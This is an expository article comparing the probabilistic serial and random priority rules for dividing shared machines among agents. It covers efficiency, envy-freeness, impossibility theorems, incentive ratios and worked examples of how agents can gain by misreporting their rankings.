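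Probabilistic serial is ordinally efficient, but it can still leave some agents worse off than random priority does. *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* shows that, when there are at least as many objects as agents, the fraction of possible combinations of rankings in which probabilistic serial stochastically dominates random priority shrinks towards zero. Random priority almost always leaves some waste, by Manea's result, but switching to probabilistic serial usually helps some agents and hurts others, as it does agents 1 and 3.

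### What singles the rule out

Efficiency and envy-freeness nearly determine the rule, and in the running example they fully determine its allocation. Agent 3 prefers B to A and the others prefer A to B, so an efficient allocation gives agent 3 none of A. Agents 1 and 2 both rank A first, and neither may envy the other, so each gets half of it. Agent 2 prefers C to B while the others prefer B to C, so efficiency requires agent 2's other half to come from C. Agents 1 and 3 therefore divide B. Both have A and B as their top two machines, so envy-freeness requires them to hold equal total shares of the pair. Agent 3's share of B must then equal agent 1's share of B plus agent 1's half of A. The two shares of B add up to 1, so agent 3 gets 3/4 and agent 1 gets 1/4.

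For other rankings, two agents' top choices may not form the same set, so a further condition is needed to single out probabilistic serial. Bogomolnaia and Heo (2012), in *Probabilistic assignment of objects*, proved that it is the only rule that combines ordinal efficiency, strong envy-freeness and *bounded invariance*, which means that if an agent changes its ranking only below some resource, nobody's share of that resource changes. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that a weaker condition is enough, in which only that agent's own share of the resource has to stay the same. Random priority also meets the weaker condition, so the two rules differ in efficiency and envy. Where agents may refuse resources, the condition also prevents an agent from increasing its share of A by claiming that no other machine is acceptable.

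Hashimoto and colleagues' other result needs only one property when there is no surplus. They call an allocation *ordinally fair* if, whenever an agent holds some of a resource, its running total of shares from its favourite down to that resource is no larger than any other agent's. Suppose agent 1 prefers machine A, agent 2 prefers machine B, and each gets half of both. Neither envies the other, since their shares are identical. But agent 2 holds part of A with a running total of 1, while agent 1's total at A is only 1/2. Ordinal fairness rules out this split and requires that each agent get its favourite.

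If supply does not exceed the number of agents and everyone accepts every resource, probabilistic serial is the only ordinally fair rule. With a surplus, it is the only ordinally fair rule that also never leaves part of a resource unused while an agent holds something it likes less. Anyone who has the rankings and the shares can therefore check an allocation without rerunning the algorithm. Under probabilistic serial, all agents that hold part of a resource have the same running total for it, equal to the time at which the resource ran out. In the example, these totals are 1/2 for A, 3/4 for B and 1 for C. The random priority shares fail the check at B, where agent 3's total is 5/6 and agent 1's is 2/3.

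### How an agent can gain by lying

Suppose agent 3 values B at 1, A at 0.9 and C at 0. If it reports its true ranking of B, A, C, it gets three quarters of B, worth 0.75. It gets none of A, because agents 1 and 2 use up A before B runs out.

If agent 3 reports A, B, C instead, all three agents start on A, which runs out at time 1/3. Agents 1 and 3 then move to B, which lasts until 5/6, and agent 2 moves to C. All three finish on C. Agent 3 ends up with 1/3 of A, 1/2 of B and 1/6 of C, worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80. The lie works because nobody takes any of B until A runs out, so agent 3 can take some of A first and then move to B.

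| Agent 3's report | Its shares of B, A, C under PS | Value | Its shares of B, A, C under RP | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C (honest) | 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 0.75 | 5/6, 0, 1/6 | 0.83 |
| A, B, C | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0.80 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0.80 |

The same lie lowers agent 3's value under random priority. Under probabilistic serial, it causes agent 2 to lose a sixth of A and gain a sixth of C, its second choice.

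The lie benefits agent 3 only if A is worth more than three quarters as much as B, and even then it can leave agent 3 worse off if the other agents report different rankings. If agents 1 and 2 had also reported B, A, C, honesty would give agent 3 a third of every machine, worth 0.63, while ranking A first would give it 2/3 of A and 1/3 of C, worth 0.60. An agent that knows nothing about the others' rankings therefore takes a risk by lying. But AI agents that share a pool repeatedly may learn those rankings, and agents that run the same model may be able to guess them.

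Probabilistic serial is still *weakly strategyproof*, meaning that no lie gives an agent a bundle that stochastically dominates its honest one. In the example, agent 3's running totals are 3/4, 3/4 and 1 when it is honest, and 1/2, 5/6 and 1 when it lies. The lie gives it less of its first choice but more of its top two combined, so neither bundle dominates.

This follows because *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* shows that honesty is optimal for an agent with lexicographic preferences when there are no more resources than agents. If a lie changes the agent's shares, the first change in its ranking must therefore be a decrease, so the resulting bundle cannot dominate the honest one. The guarantee only excludes lies that benefit the agent under *every* set of values that fits its ranking. Agent 3 knows its own values, so it only needs a lie that benefits it under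 those.

Even the weak guarantee fails when resources outnumber agents and the agents keep drawing until everything is gone. Suppose agent 1 ranks four machines A, B, C, D and agent 2 ranks them B, C, D, A. If both report honestly, agent 1 takes all of A, agent 2 takes all of B, and they split C and D. If agent 1 falsely reports B as its first choice, the two split B, then agent 1 takes all of A while agent 2 takes all of C, and they split D as before. Agent 1 now gets half of B instead of half of C, and the rest of its share is unchanged, so it is better off under any values that fit its true ranking.

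Li, Sun and Xing (2024), in *Bounding the Incentive Ratio of the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, put the largest factor by which an agent can raise its utility by misreporting its preferences at 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n agents and any number of resources. The largest factor is 1.5 when there are as many resources as agents.

### What a ranking leaves out

Even honest rankings don't show how much agents want each resource. Garg and colleagues give an example in which three agents all rank three machines in the order A, B, C. All three value A at 3 and C at 1, but agents 1 and 2 value B at 1.1, while agent 3 values it at 2.9. Probabilistic serial gives everyone a third of each machine, worth 1.7 to agents 1 and 2 and 2.3 to agent 3. If agent 3 took all of B and the others split A and C equally, the values would be 2, 2 and 2.9. Everyone would be better off, and nobody would envy anyone else's share. Random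 priority also gives everyone thirds here, so it misses the same improvement.

*Approximate Efficiency in Matching Markets* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) introduced approximate Pareto efficiency to measure such losses. An allocation is within a factor γ of Pareto efficiency if no other allocation gives every agent at least γ times its current value, and some agent more than that. Another measure is *Nash welfare*, the geometric mean of the agents' values. It rises by the same proportion whichever agent's value doubles, and it falls to zero if any agent gets nothing. Changing the units of one agent's values does not affect how two allocations compare. In the example, Nash welfare is 1.88 under probabilistic serial and 2.26 in the alternative.

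Garg and colleagues prove that probabilistic serial is within a factor of ln n + 1 of the best possible on both measures. The proof starts from the moment the t-th resource runs out. By then the agents have drawn at least t units in total, so at least t/n units of time have passed. Each agent has spent all that time on resources it likes at least as much as this one. Its final value is therefore at least t/n times its value for a full unit of the resource, so a full unit is worth at most n/t times what the agent gets in total.

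Now take any other allocation x and divide each agent's value in it by the agent's value under probabilistic serial. Because the shares of each resource add up to at most one, the t-th resource adds at most n/t to the sum of these ratios. Averaging over the agents gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i(x)}{u_i(\mathrm{PS})}\;\le\;1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\;\le\;\ln n+1,$$

where $u_i$ is agent i's value. If the average ratio is at most this number, the ratios cannot all reach it with one of them above it, which proves the bound for Pareto efficiency. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the bound for Nash welfare follows too. The sum in the middle is 2.9 for 10 agents and 5.2 for 100. Immorlica and colleagues had already found cases in which every agent could gain by a factor proportional to ln n, so the bound has the right order of growth.

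The loss in total value can be much larger. Suppose 100 agents rank 100 machines identically. Ten flexible agents value each of the top ten machines at about 1 and the rest at about 0, while the other ninety value only the top machine, also at 1. Probabilistic serial gives every agent a hundredth of every machine, so each flexible agent gets a value of about 0.1 and each of the others gets 0.01, for a total of about 1.9. Giving each flexible agent one of the top ten machines would raise the total to about 10, roughly five times as much. With 10,000 agents, 100 of them flexible about the top 100 machines, the same change would raise the total about 50-fold. Garg and colleagues cite a proof that the worst loss grows in proportion to the square root of the number of agents.

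The measures differ because the allocation with the highest total leaves ninety agents with nothing. An allocation that benefits everyone can raise the ninety agents' values by at most 11%, since they already hold 90% of the top machine. The example's allocation is therefore within a factor of 1.11 of Pareto efficiency, although its total value is a fifth of the maximum. An operator that runs all the agents for one company may care mostly about the total. If the agents work for separate customers, the Pareto measure is more relevant, because one customer gains nothing when another does better.

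Random priority gives the same shares as probabilistic serial whenever all rankings agree, so its total value falls just as far in this example. Garg and colleagues' proof does not directly apply to random priority, because the order in which resources run out under that rule changes from draw to draw. Immorlica and colleagues found that two rules from school choice do better than random priority by their measure. One is the Boston mechanism, which favours applicants who list a school first. Their work on *Raffles* also found that standard rules based on rankings can lose arbitrarily much value when the number of claimants is very large. Che and Kojima showed that random priority and probabilistic serial converge in markets with many copies of each resource, so both rules have this weakness in those markets.

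These are worst cases. If value falls in equal steps from an agent's first choice to its last, any rule in which agents choose in turn achieves at least half of the best possible total, because the agent that chooses t-th gets its t-th choice or better. *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money* (2011) makes this argument and proves that both rules achieve at least about two thirds in large problems where nearly everyone could get close to a first choice. It also proves that probabilistic serial achieves at least 66% in any problem where value falls in equal steps.

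An operator could instead ask the agents for their values. If they report truthfully, an efficient algorithm by Garg and colleagues finds an envy-free allocation within a factor of about 1.44 of Pareto efficiency, for any number of agents. But agents can exaggerate their values too. *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (2015) considers agents that each report whatever serves them best given the others' reports. Even then, the total value under probabilistic serial or random priority stays within a factor of order √n of the best possible, where n is the number of agents. In the worst case no rule does better, including those that ask for values.

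*Raffles* describes a way for agents to show how much they want something without stating values. Each agent gets the same number of tickets and divides them among buckets, one for each resource, and the operator draws winners from the buckets. An agent that badly wants one machine can put all its tickets there, giving up its chances elsewhere. Immorlica and colleagues prove that raffles are approximately Pareto efficient when the number of agents is very large. In their simulations, raffles performed about as well as Hylland and Zeckhauser's artificial-credit scheme, and often better than rules based on rankings.

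## Why no rule has every property, and when the conflict disappears

Random priority is strategyproof, and probabilistic serial is ordinally efficient. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that with at least four agents and as many objects as agents, no rule can have both properties and also give identical shares to agents with identical reports. With three or fewer agents, any lottery over efficient outcomes is also ordinally efficient, so random priority has all three properties.

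### How the properties collide

*Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (Mennle and Seuken, 2020) gives a proof that uses only arithmetic. It starts from what strategyproofness requires when an agent swaps two adjacent machines in its ranking. Suppose agent 4 changes its report from A, B, C, D to A, B, D, C. Its favourite machine, its top two and its full set of four stay the same. If one report gave a larger total share of any of these sets, an agent whose true ranking was the other one would gain by misreporting. Agent 4's shares of A and B therefore cannot change, and only its shares of C and D can.

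Mennle and Seuken break strategyproofness into three conditions on such swaps. *Upper invariance* means that the agent's shares of everything ranked above the swapped pair stay the same. *Lower invariance* means that its shares of everything ranked below the pair stay the same. *Swap monotonicity* means that if the agent's shares change at all, it gets more of the resource it moved up and less of the other.

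Suppose a rule had all three of Bogomolnaia and Moulin's properties. Let agents 1 and 2 always report A, B, C, D. The table shows how many minutes of each machine's one-hour block the rule would have to give agents 3 and 4.

| Case | Agent 3 reports | Agent 4 reports | Agent 3's minutes on A, B, C, D | Agent 4's minutes on A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 15, 15, 15, 15 |
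| 2 | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C | 15, 15, 20, 10 | 15, 15, 0, 30 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | A, D, B, C | 15, 20, 20, 5 | 15, 0, 0, 45 |
| 4 | A, B, D, C | A, B, D, C | 15, 15, 0, 30 | 15, 15, 0, 30 |
| 5 | A, B, D, C | A, D, B, C | 15, 20, 10, 15 | 15, 0, 0, 45 |
| 6 | B, A, C, D | A, B, C, D | 0, 30, 15, 15 | 20, 10, 15, 15 |
| 7 | B, A, C, D | A, D, B, C | 0, 35, 20, 5 | 20, 0, 0, 40 |

In case 1, all reports are identical, so each agent gets a quarter of everything. In case 2, agent 4 swaps C and D in its report and keeps its quarters of A and B. It is now the only agent that prefers D to C, so an efficient rule gives it no C and half of D. The other three agents have identical reports and divide the rest evenly. The remaining cases follow in the same way.

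The contradiction comes when agent 3 reports B, A, D, C and agent 4 reports A, D, B, C. Agent 3 can reach this report from case 5 by swapping A and B, so its time on C must stay at 10 minutes. It can also reach it from case 7 by swapping C and D, so it keeps 35 minutes on B and none on A. Agent 4 gets 20 minutes on A and none on B, which leaves agents 1 and 2 with 20 minutes on A and 12.5 on B each. Under efficiency, these two get no time on D, so each must get its remaining 27.5 minutes on C. That leaves only 5 minutes on C for agent 3, which must get 10.

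For larger groups, each extra agent gets an extra machine that it ranks first and everyone else ranks last, and the same contradiction follows.

The proof doesn't use swap monotonicity, so the two invariance conditions are enough to cause the conflict. Probabilistic serial satisfies swap monotonicity and upper invariance but not lower invariance. In the three-agent example, agent 3 ranks C last whether it reports its true ranking B, A, C or the false ranking A, B, C. Yet under probabilistic serial, the false report lowers its share of C from 1/4 to 1/6, and the difference goes to A and B, which it prefers. Under random priority, its share of C is 1/6 with either report.

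Mennle and Seuken prove that no rule can keep probabilistic serial's other good properties while failing upper invariance instead of lower invariance. Those properties are ordinal efficiency, independence from the names of agents and machines, and *non-bossiness*, which means that an agent cannot change anyone else's shares without changing its own.

### Reporting values, and asking for more fairness

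Asking agents for values instead of rankings does not remove the conflict. Zhou proved in 1990 that with three or more agents, no rule based on reported values can at once be strategyproof, treat agents with identical values equally, and always pick shares where raising one agent's expected value would mean lowering another's. *Note on Gale's conjecture in one-sided matching problems* (Anno, 2024) recounts this result.

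Anno gives a short proof that needs an even weaker fairness condition. Its last step considers three agents who all value machine A at 1. Agent 1 values B at 0.5, agent 2 values it at 0.6, and neither has any use for C. Agent 3 has some use for C and none for B. A rule with all three properties would have to give each agent a third of A and give agent 2, which values B more than agent 1 does, two thirds of B. Agent 1 would get the last third of B and a third of C, for a total value of 0.33 + 0.17 = 0.50. If agent 1 claimed to value B at 0.7, it would get the two thirds of B instead and its value would rise to 0.67, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

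*Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment* (Nesterov, 2014) considers rules that use only agents' rankings and varies the fairness requirement. It shows that with three or more agents, no strategyproof rule can be envy-free and also produce only efficient outcomes after the draw. Another strategyproof rule with only efficient outcomes could therefore reduce the envy under random priority but not eliminate it. With four or more agents, a strategyproof and ordinally efficient rule cannot be weakly envy-free, nor can it guarantee every agent at least as much as an equal split. Random priority provides both guarantees, so replacing it with a strategyproof and ordinally efficient rule would mean losing both.

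An operator that cares most about preventing envy could keep strategyproofness and give up efficiency, but the loss would be large. Basteck and Ehlers cite their earlier result that, with n agents and n objects, a strategyproof, envy-free rule that always hands out every object can guarantee an efficient outcome with probability at most 2/n. For 20 agents, that is at most 10%.

### Honest rules other than random priority

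An operator that insists on strategyproofness, efficient outcomes after the draw and equal treatment of equals must use random priority when there are three agents and three objects, because Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that no other rule has all three properties. Whether this held for larger groups remained open for about two decades. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) settles every case in which each agent accepts every object. In these cases, random priority is the only rule with the three properties when there are at most three agents, and when four agents face exactly four objects. For all other sizes, other rules also have them.

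Suppose two tools have one free seat each, and four agents each want one seat and would accept either. Agents 1 and 2 prefer tool A, and agents 3 and 4 prefer tool B. All four do better under probabilistic serial than under random priority, because probabilistic serial gives each a 1/2 chance of its favourite seat and no chance of the other. The same happened with machines A and B in the earlier four-agent example.

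Probabilistic serial is also strategyproof here. All four agents draw until both seats are gone, so each has a total chance of 1/2 whatever it reports. An agent that reports honestly gets at least as much of its favourite as it would with a false report. The same holds for any number of agents competing for two such seats, so the conflict does not arise when only two things are scarce and everyone would take either. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes as many objects as agents.

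Random priority isolates agents from one another in a way the alternatives do not. Basteck shows that it is the only rule with the three properties that also meets the following condition. If an agent swaps two adjacent options in its ranking and its chance of some result stays the same, then the probabilities of what everyone else gets when the agent gets that result must also stay the same.

In the seat example, agent 1 goes without a seat half the time. Under random priority this happens when its turn comes third or fourth, and by then its report has no effect on anyone. Under probabilistic serial, when agent 1 gets no seat, its report still affects agent 2's chance of getting A. Agent 2 is certain to have A if agent 1 reported A first. If agent 1 reported B first, agent 2's chance is only two thirds, provided the lottery treats agents with identical reports alike.

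Ben Zaquen and Holzman also checked whether milder conditions would single out random priority. They added bounded invariance, which helps single out probabilistic serial, and then two further conditions. In sufficiently large problems, other rules still satisfied them all.

### Agents that refuse some machines

So far every agent has accepted every machine, but a job that needs a lot of memory cannot run on a small card. When agents can refuse machines, random priority can leave a machine idle under some orders, while an agent that would accept it gets no machine under others.

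Basteck and Ehlers give an example with four agents and three machines, A, B and C. In order of preference, agent 1 accepts A and C, agent 2 accepts B and C, and agents 3 and 4 accept B and A.

| Agent | Accepts, in order | Shares of A, B, C under random priority | Shares of A, B, C under probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | 7/12, 0, 1/4 | 5/9, 0, 7/18 |
| 2 | B, C | 0, 1/3, 7/12 | 0, 1/3, 11/18 |
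| 3 and 4 | B, A | 5/24, 1/3, 0 | 2/9, 1/3, 0 |

Under random priority, C is idle when agents 1 and 2 take the first two turns, which happens in 4 of the 24 orders. They take A and B, and the other two agents cannot use C. Agent 1 gets no machine in four different orders, those in which it comes last and agent 2 does not come first. Agents 3 and 4 then hold A and B, and agent 2 holds C. So C is idle a sixth of the time, and agent 1, which would accept C, gets nothing a sixth of the time. These outcomes never occur in the same draw, so reassigning C after the draw would not help. An operator that set shares directly could give agent 1 the idle sixth of C without reducing any other agent's share. Probabilistic serial uses all three machines fully.

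Basteck and Ehlers prove that with at least four agents and three objects, any rule that is strategyproof, treats equals equally and has efficient outcomes will in some case leave both an agent and an object it would accept unassigned with probability at least 1/6. Random priority never exceeds 1/6 when there are exactly four agents or exactly three objects, so in those problems it is as good as any rule in the class by this measure. Some other rules in the class reach 5/24. Counting together all the agents that would accept an idle object, the unavoidable waste is at least 1/4 of that object.

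The waste persists in a large fleet made up of separate groups. Suppose a company has 100 groups like this one, perhaps because each group's data has to stay in its own region. Random priority would then leave about 17 of the 300 machines idle on average. The operator can use them for background work from outside the pool.

Basteck and Ehlers also consider a rule that holds a separate lottery for each machine. Agents apply to their favourite machine, which goes provisionally to the applicant with the best place in its lottery, and rejected agents apply to their next choice. This rule is strategyproof, and in the example it cuts C's idle time from 1/6 to 1/9. But two agents can end up with machines they would both rather swap. Two agents with the same ranking can also get different shares of a machine they both accept, just because one of them accepts one more machine.

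### When all agents want the same machines

The conflict shrinks when every resource has many identical copies, and it disappears when all agents rank the resources alike and differ only in the worst one they will accept. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2002), in *A simple random assignment problem with a unique solution*, proved that probabilistic serial is then the only rule that is strategyproof, ordinally efficient and fair to equals. In one of their examples, agents share time on machines that differ in quality, and each agent needs a minimum quality. In another, jobs with different deadlines wait for one server.

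Suppose four machines are ranked A to D, from best to worst. Agent 1 can use only A, agent 2 can use A and B, agent 3 can use A, B and C, and agent 4 can use all four.

| Agent | Shares of A, B, C, D under random priority | Shares of A, B, C, D under probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/3, 0, 0 | 1/4, 1/3, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 0 | 1/4, 1/3, 5/12, 0 |
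| 4 | 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 1/24 | 1/4, 1/3, 5/12, 0 |

Agents 1 and 2 get the same from both rules, and agents 3 and 4 do better under probabilistic serial. Bogomolnaia and Moulin cite a proof by Crès and Moulin that whenever agents agree in this way, probabilistic serial gives every agent at least as good a bundle as random priority does, whatever the agents' exact values.

An agent gains nothing by lying because all the agents draw on the same machine at the same time, so none can draw on its second choice while its favourite is still available. An agent can misreport only where its list ends. If it claims to accept fewer machines than it does, it gives up time it could have used. If it claims to accept more, it gains only time on machines it cannot use, since the operator has already divided the better ones.

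This seems a good fit for agents that all prefer faster hardware but have different minimum needs, though their rankings may not match exactly. According to *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* (2023), the 2001 impossibility returns even when agents agree on the ranking of all objects but one, so the conflict can return because of a single type of chip that is fast for some jobs and slow for others.

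Ties in the agents' rankings cause a similar conflict. A job with a minimum need may run equally well on everything above that minimum, and a job with a deadline may be worth the same whether it finishes at noon or at one. *A Note on the Assignment Problem with Uniform Preferences* (Sethuraman and Ye, 2018) studies agents that rank objects in the same order but may be indifferent between neighbouring ones. With four or more agents, no rule is strategyproof, ordinally efficient and fair to equals. With three or more, a rule that is free of envy and has efficient outcomes is not even weakly strategyproof, so an agent can sometimes lie and get a bundle that is better under every set of values that fits its ranking.

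The proof for three agents compares two sets of reports. Agent 1 ranks the machines A, B, C in that order, and agent 2 prefers A but is indifferent between B and C. Suppose agent 3 can use A and B equally well and likes C less. If it reports this truthfully, an efficient rule gives it none of A, because agents 1 and 2 both prefer A to B. To avoid envy, the rule must then give agent 3 three quarters of B and a quarter of C. If agent 3 instead claims to rank the machines A, B, C, the rule must give it a third of A, half of B and a sixth of C. In a one-hour slot, the false report raises its time on the two machines it likes from 45 minutes to 50.

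Ties that all agents share cause no problems. If every agent regards two GPUs as identical, the operator can treat them as one resource with twice the supply, and the argument for honesty still holds. Problems come from ties that only some agents share, which are likely when agents have different minimum needs.

### Mixing the two rules

An operator can also settle for some of each property by mixing the two rules. *Hybrid Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2013) shows that running random priority with probability w and probabilistic serial otherwise gives up some honesty in return for some efficiency. It also gives an algorithm for finding the largest weight that probabilistic serial can have at a required level of honesty.

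*Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) introduces a way to measure how strongly a rule encourages honesty. For a number r between 0 and 1, a rule is r-partially strategyproof if honesty is optimal for every agent that values its last choice at 0 and each resource at no more than r times the one ranked just above it. At r = 1 this is ordinary strategyproofness. At r = 0.8, agents cannot gain by lying if they value each choice at least 20% less than the one before it, but agents with nearly interchangeable options may still gain.

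In the three-agent example, agent 3 ranks the machines B, A, C and considers claiming A, B, C. Let B be worth 1, A worth v and C worth 0. Honesty gives agent 3 an expected 5/6 under random priority and 3/4 under probabilistic serial. The lie gives it 1/2 + v/3 under both. In a mixture, the lie therefore pays only if

$$v > \frac{3}{4} + \frac{w}{4}.$$

An even mixture of the two rules raises the threshold from 75% under pure probabilistic serial to 87.5%. If the operator knows that every job's second-best machine is worth at most 80% as much to it as its best, running random priority one time in five is enough to deter this lie.

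The drawback of the mixture is waste. In the four-agent example, random priority leaves each agent with a twelfth of a machine that it would trade away, and an even mixture leaves it with a twenty-fourth. Where probabilistic serial helps some agents and hurts others, mixing does the same to a lesser degree, so the efficiency gain is clear only in problems where every agent prefers probabilistic serial. The operator also has to collect the rankings before it draws which rule to use, or commit to the averaged shares. Otherwise, an agent that knew probabilistic serial would be used would have the same incentive to misreport its ranking as before.

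An operator can test a rule for this kind of honesty by checking only the lies that swap two neighbours in an agent's ranking. With ten machines, an agent has 3,628,799 possible false rankings, and nine of them are neighbour swaps. *Local Sufficiency for Partial Strategyproofness* (2020) contains a proof that a rule that passes the test for neighbour swaps at level r passes it for all lies at level r². If an operator found no profitable swap at r = 0.9, whatever the other agents reported, it could rely on honesty from every agent that values each machine at no more than 81% of the one ranked just above it.

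## How much an agent can gain by misreporting its ranking

Under probabilistic serial, agent 3 in the running example could raise its value from 0.75 to 0.80 by ranking A above B, a gain of about 7%. The incentive ratio is the largest such gain over all cases. Let $P_i$ be agent i's true ranking, $P_i'$ any other ranking it might report, and $P_{-i}$ the reports of all the other agents. If $x_i$ stands for the shares that agent i receives and $v_i$ for its value, the ratio is

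$$R=\sup_{v_i,\,P_{-i},\,P_i'}\;\frac{v_i\big(x_i(P_i',P_{-i})\big)}{v_i\big(x_i(P_i,P_{-i})\big)}.$$

The supremum, the smallest number that no case exceeds, is taken over all values that fit the agent's true ranking, all reports by the other agents and all possible lies. Only one agent lies at a time, but that agent knows all the other reports and picks the best possible lie.

### The largest possible gain

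*Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Wang, Wei and Zhang, 2020) proves that, under probabilistic serial, an agent can increase its value by a factor of at most 1.5 by misreporting when there are no more resources than agents. The first step of the proof is to identify the kind of agent that can gain most. An agent's value is a weighted sum of its running totals, so the factor by which a lie changes its value is a weighted average of the factors by which the lie changes each running total, and cannot exceed the largest of them. The worst case is therefore an agent that values its top k resources almost equally and the rest at almost nothing, for whichever k gives the largest factor.

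As in the proof of envy-freeness, such an agent gets value T by reporting honestly, where T is the time at which the last of its k useful resources runs out. No agent can draw more than one unit in total, so if T is at least 2/3, misreporting can raise the agent's value by at most 50%.

If T is below 1/2, the proof compares the real procedure with one in which the agent is absent. Wang and colleagues show that pausing an agent never makes any resource run out sooner, so an agent that misreports cannot get more than the time its useful resources would last without it. If only one machine is useful to the agent, the agent draws at most T of it, so the others draw at least 1 − T, which is more than T. At least two other agents are therefore drawing on the machine at the end. Without the agent, they need at most T/2 more time to use up its share, so the machine lasts at most 1.5 T.

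This comparison fails when T is between 1/2 and 2/3, since there may be only one other agent on a machine, and the proof needs a finer analysis. The largest gains also occur in this range. Suppose twelve agents share twelve machines. Agent 1's job runs almost equally well on six of them, A and B1 to B5, and not at all on the other six. Agent 1 slightly prefers A to B1 to B5. Agent 2 also ranks A first. The other ten agents rank B1 to B5 first, in that order, and A last.

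If agent 1 reports its ranking honestly, it shares A with agent 2 until time 1/2. By then the other ten agents have used up B1 to B5, so agent 1 gets half a useful machine. If agent 1 instead ranks B1 to B5 ahead of A, it and the other ten use up those five machines by time 5/11. Agent 2 has taken only 5/11 of A by then, and agents 1 and 2 split the remaining 6/11 equally. Agent 1 gets 5/11 + 3/11 = 8/11 of a useful machine, 45% more than its honest share. Agent 2 also gains, and each of the other ten loses just under three minutes of an hour on a machine it likes. With more agents in the same pattern, agent 1's gain approaches 50%.

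Li and colleagues allow resources to outnumber agents, with every agent drawing until nothing is left, and their limit is $2 - 1/2^{n-1}$ for n agents. Their smallest example is the earlier case of two agents and four machines, with machine D removed. Agent 1 ranks the remaining machines A, B, C and values them at 1, just under 1 and 0, while agent 2 ranks them B, C, A. If agent 1 reports honestly, it gets A and half of C, worth 1. If it ranks B first, it gets A and half of B, worth just under 1.5, the limit for two agents.

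The lie works because nobody else wants A, so agent 1 can leave it until last. Adding a third agent gives agent 1 another machine to take a share of. Suppose agent 1 finds A, B and C almost equally useful, agent 2 ranks B first, agent 3 ranks C first, and agents 2 and 3 both rank three other machines next, which agent 1 cannot use. If agent 1 reports honestly, it gets only A, worth 1. If it reports B, C, A, it takes half of B by time 1/2, then half of the remaining C (a quarter of the machine) by time 3/4, and then all of A, for a total value of nearly 1.75. Each further agent with a different favourite adds half as much value as the one before, so the total approaches 2. With ten agents, as agent 1's values for the machines become equal, the limit is 1.998.

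A factor of 2 is not unusual for rules of this kind. Li and colleagues cite proofs that the ratio is also 2 when agents pick whole items in turn, round after round. The ratio has no upper limit for the rule that maximises Nash welfare over whole items.

### How often lies pay, and by how much

Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2014), in *Strategic aspects of the probabilistic serial rule for the allocation of goods*, measured how often at least one agent could gain by lying about its ranking. They generated 1,000 sets of rankings and values for each combination of one to eight agents and one to eight objects. The share of cases in which some agent could gain rose with the number of objects per agent, to around 99%. It was lower when agents ranked the objects along a common scale, each with its own favourite point. They found no profitable lies when there were as many agents as objects and each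 choice was worth half as much as the one before.

A count of this kind includes every gain, however small. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the average gain was only about 2% to 6%. Profitable lies under probabilistic serial therefore seem to be common, but most gain so little that a small effort to find them would cancel the benefit.

In small problems, values that fall by half at each step are a natural dividing line between agents that can gain by lying and those that cannot. In the three-agent example, lying helped only when the second choice was worth more than 75% of the first. *Partial Strategyproofness* shows that with four agents and four machines this limit drops to 50%, if the last choice is worth nothing. Any agent whose values fall more slowly can gain by lying in some situation. This is not always true with five agents and five machines, where a computer search through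 all rankings and lies found an agent that could not gain even though its values fall more slowly than by half.

An agent's gain from misreporting depends as much on what it knows about the other agents as on its own values. Suppose it knows nothing about the others and regards all rankings they might report as equally likely. Its expected share of the machine it lists k-th is then the same whichever machine that is. Under probabilistic serial, moving a machine up the list never reduces an agent's share of it, so these expected shares fall from the top of the list to the bottom. The agent therefore does best by listing the machines in its true order.

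*Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility* (2020) studies this weaker kind of honesty, in which an agent's expected shares from an honest report must dominate those from any lie, given its beliefs. If a rule keeps this property when beliefs shift slightly, and never reduces an agent's share of a resource when the agent ranks that resource higher, the rule must be strategyproof. Probabilistic serial is not strategyproof, so a lie can be profitable under some values even when an agent's beliefs are close to complete ignorance. With four or more agents, no ordinally efficient rule that treats equals equally keeps the property when beliefs shift slightly.

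### Many copies of each resource

An agent gains from a lie by changing when resources run out, and it has less influence over this when many others draw on the same resource. Suppose the running example has q copies of each machine and q agents with each of the three rankings. One agent that ranks the machines B, A, C considers reporting A, B, C instead. As before, B is worth 1 to it, A is worth v and C is worth 0.

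The lie moves the time at which A runs out from 1/2 to q/(2q + 1), and the liar spends that long on A instead of B. This costs it (1 − v) for each unit of A. In return, B lasts longer, and the liar's combined share of A and B rises by 1/(4(2q + 1)). The lie pays only if the gain exceeds the cost, which simplifies to

$$v > 1-\frac{1}{4q}.$$

The threshold is 75% with one copy of each machine, as before, and 97.5% with ten. An agent that values A at 0.9 gains from the lie with one or two copies, but not with three.

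Kojima and Manea (2010), in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism*, proved that for a fixed set of resource types and an agent with given values, honesty is optimal once every type has enough copies, whatever the other agents report and however many there are. About 1.76 × D/d copies of each type are sufficient, where D is the gap in value between the agent's best choice and getting nothing, and d is the smallest gap between two neighbouring choices, with nothing as the last of them. The agent that values B at 1, A at 0.9 and C at 0 has D = 1 and d = 0.1, so 18 copies of each type guarantee that honesty is optimal for it. Three copies were enough against the particular rankings above. If the agent valued A at 0.99, the guarantee would need 177 copies.

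The theorem therefore doesn't make probabilistic serial strategyproof for any fixed supply, because an agent that values two options closely enough may still gain by lying. But it would gain little, since it hardly cares which of the two it gets.

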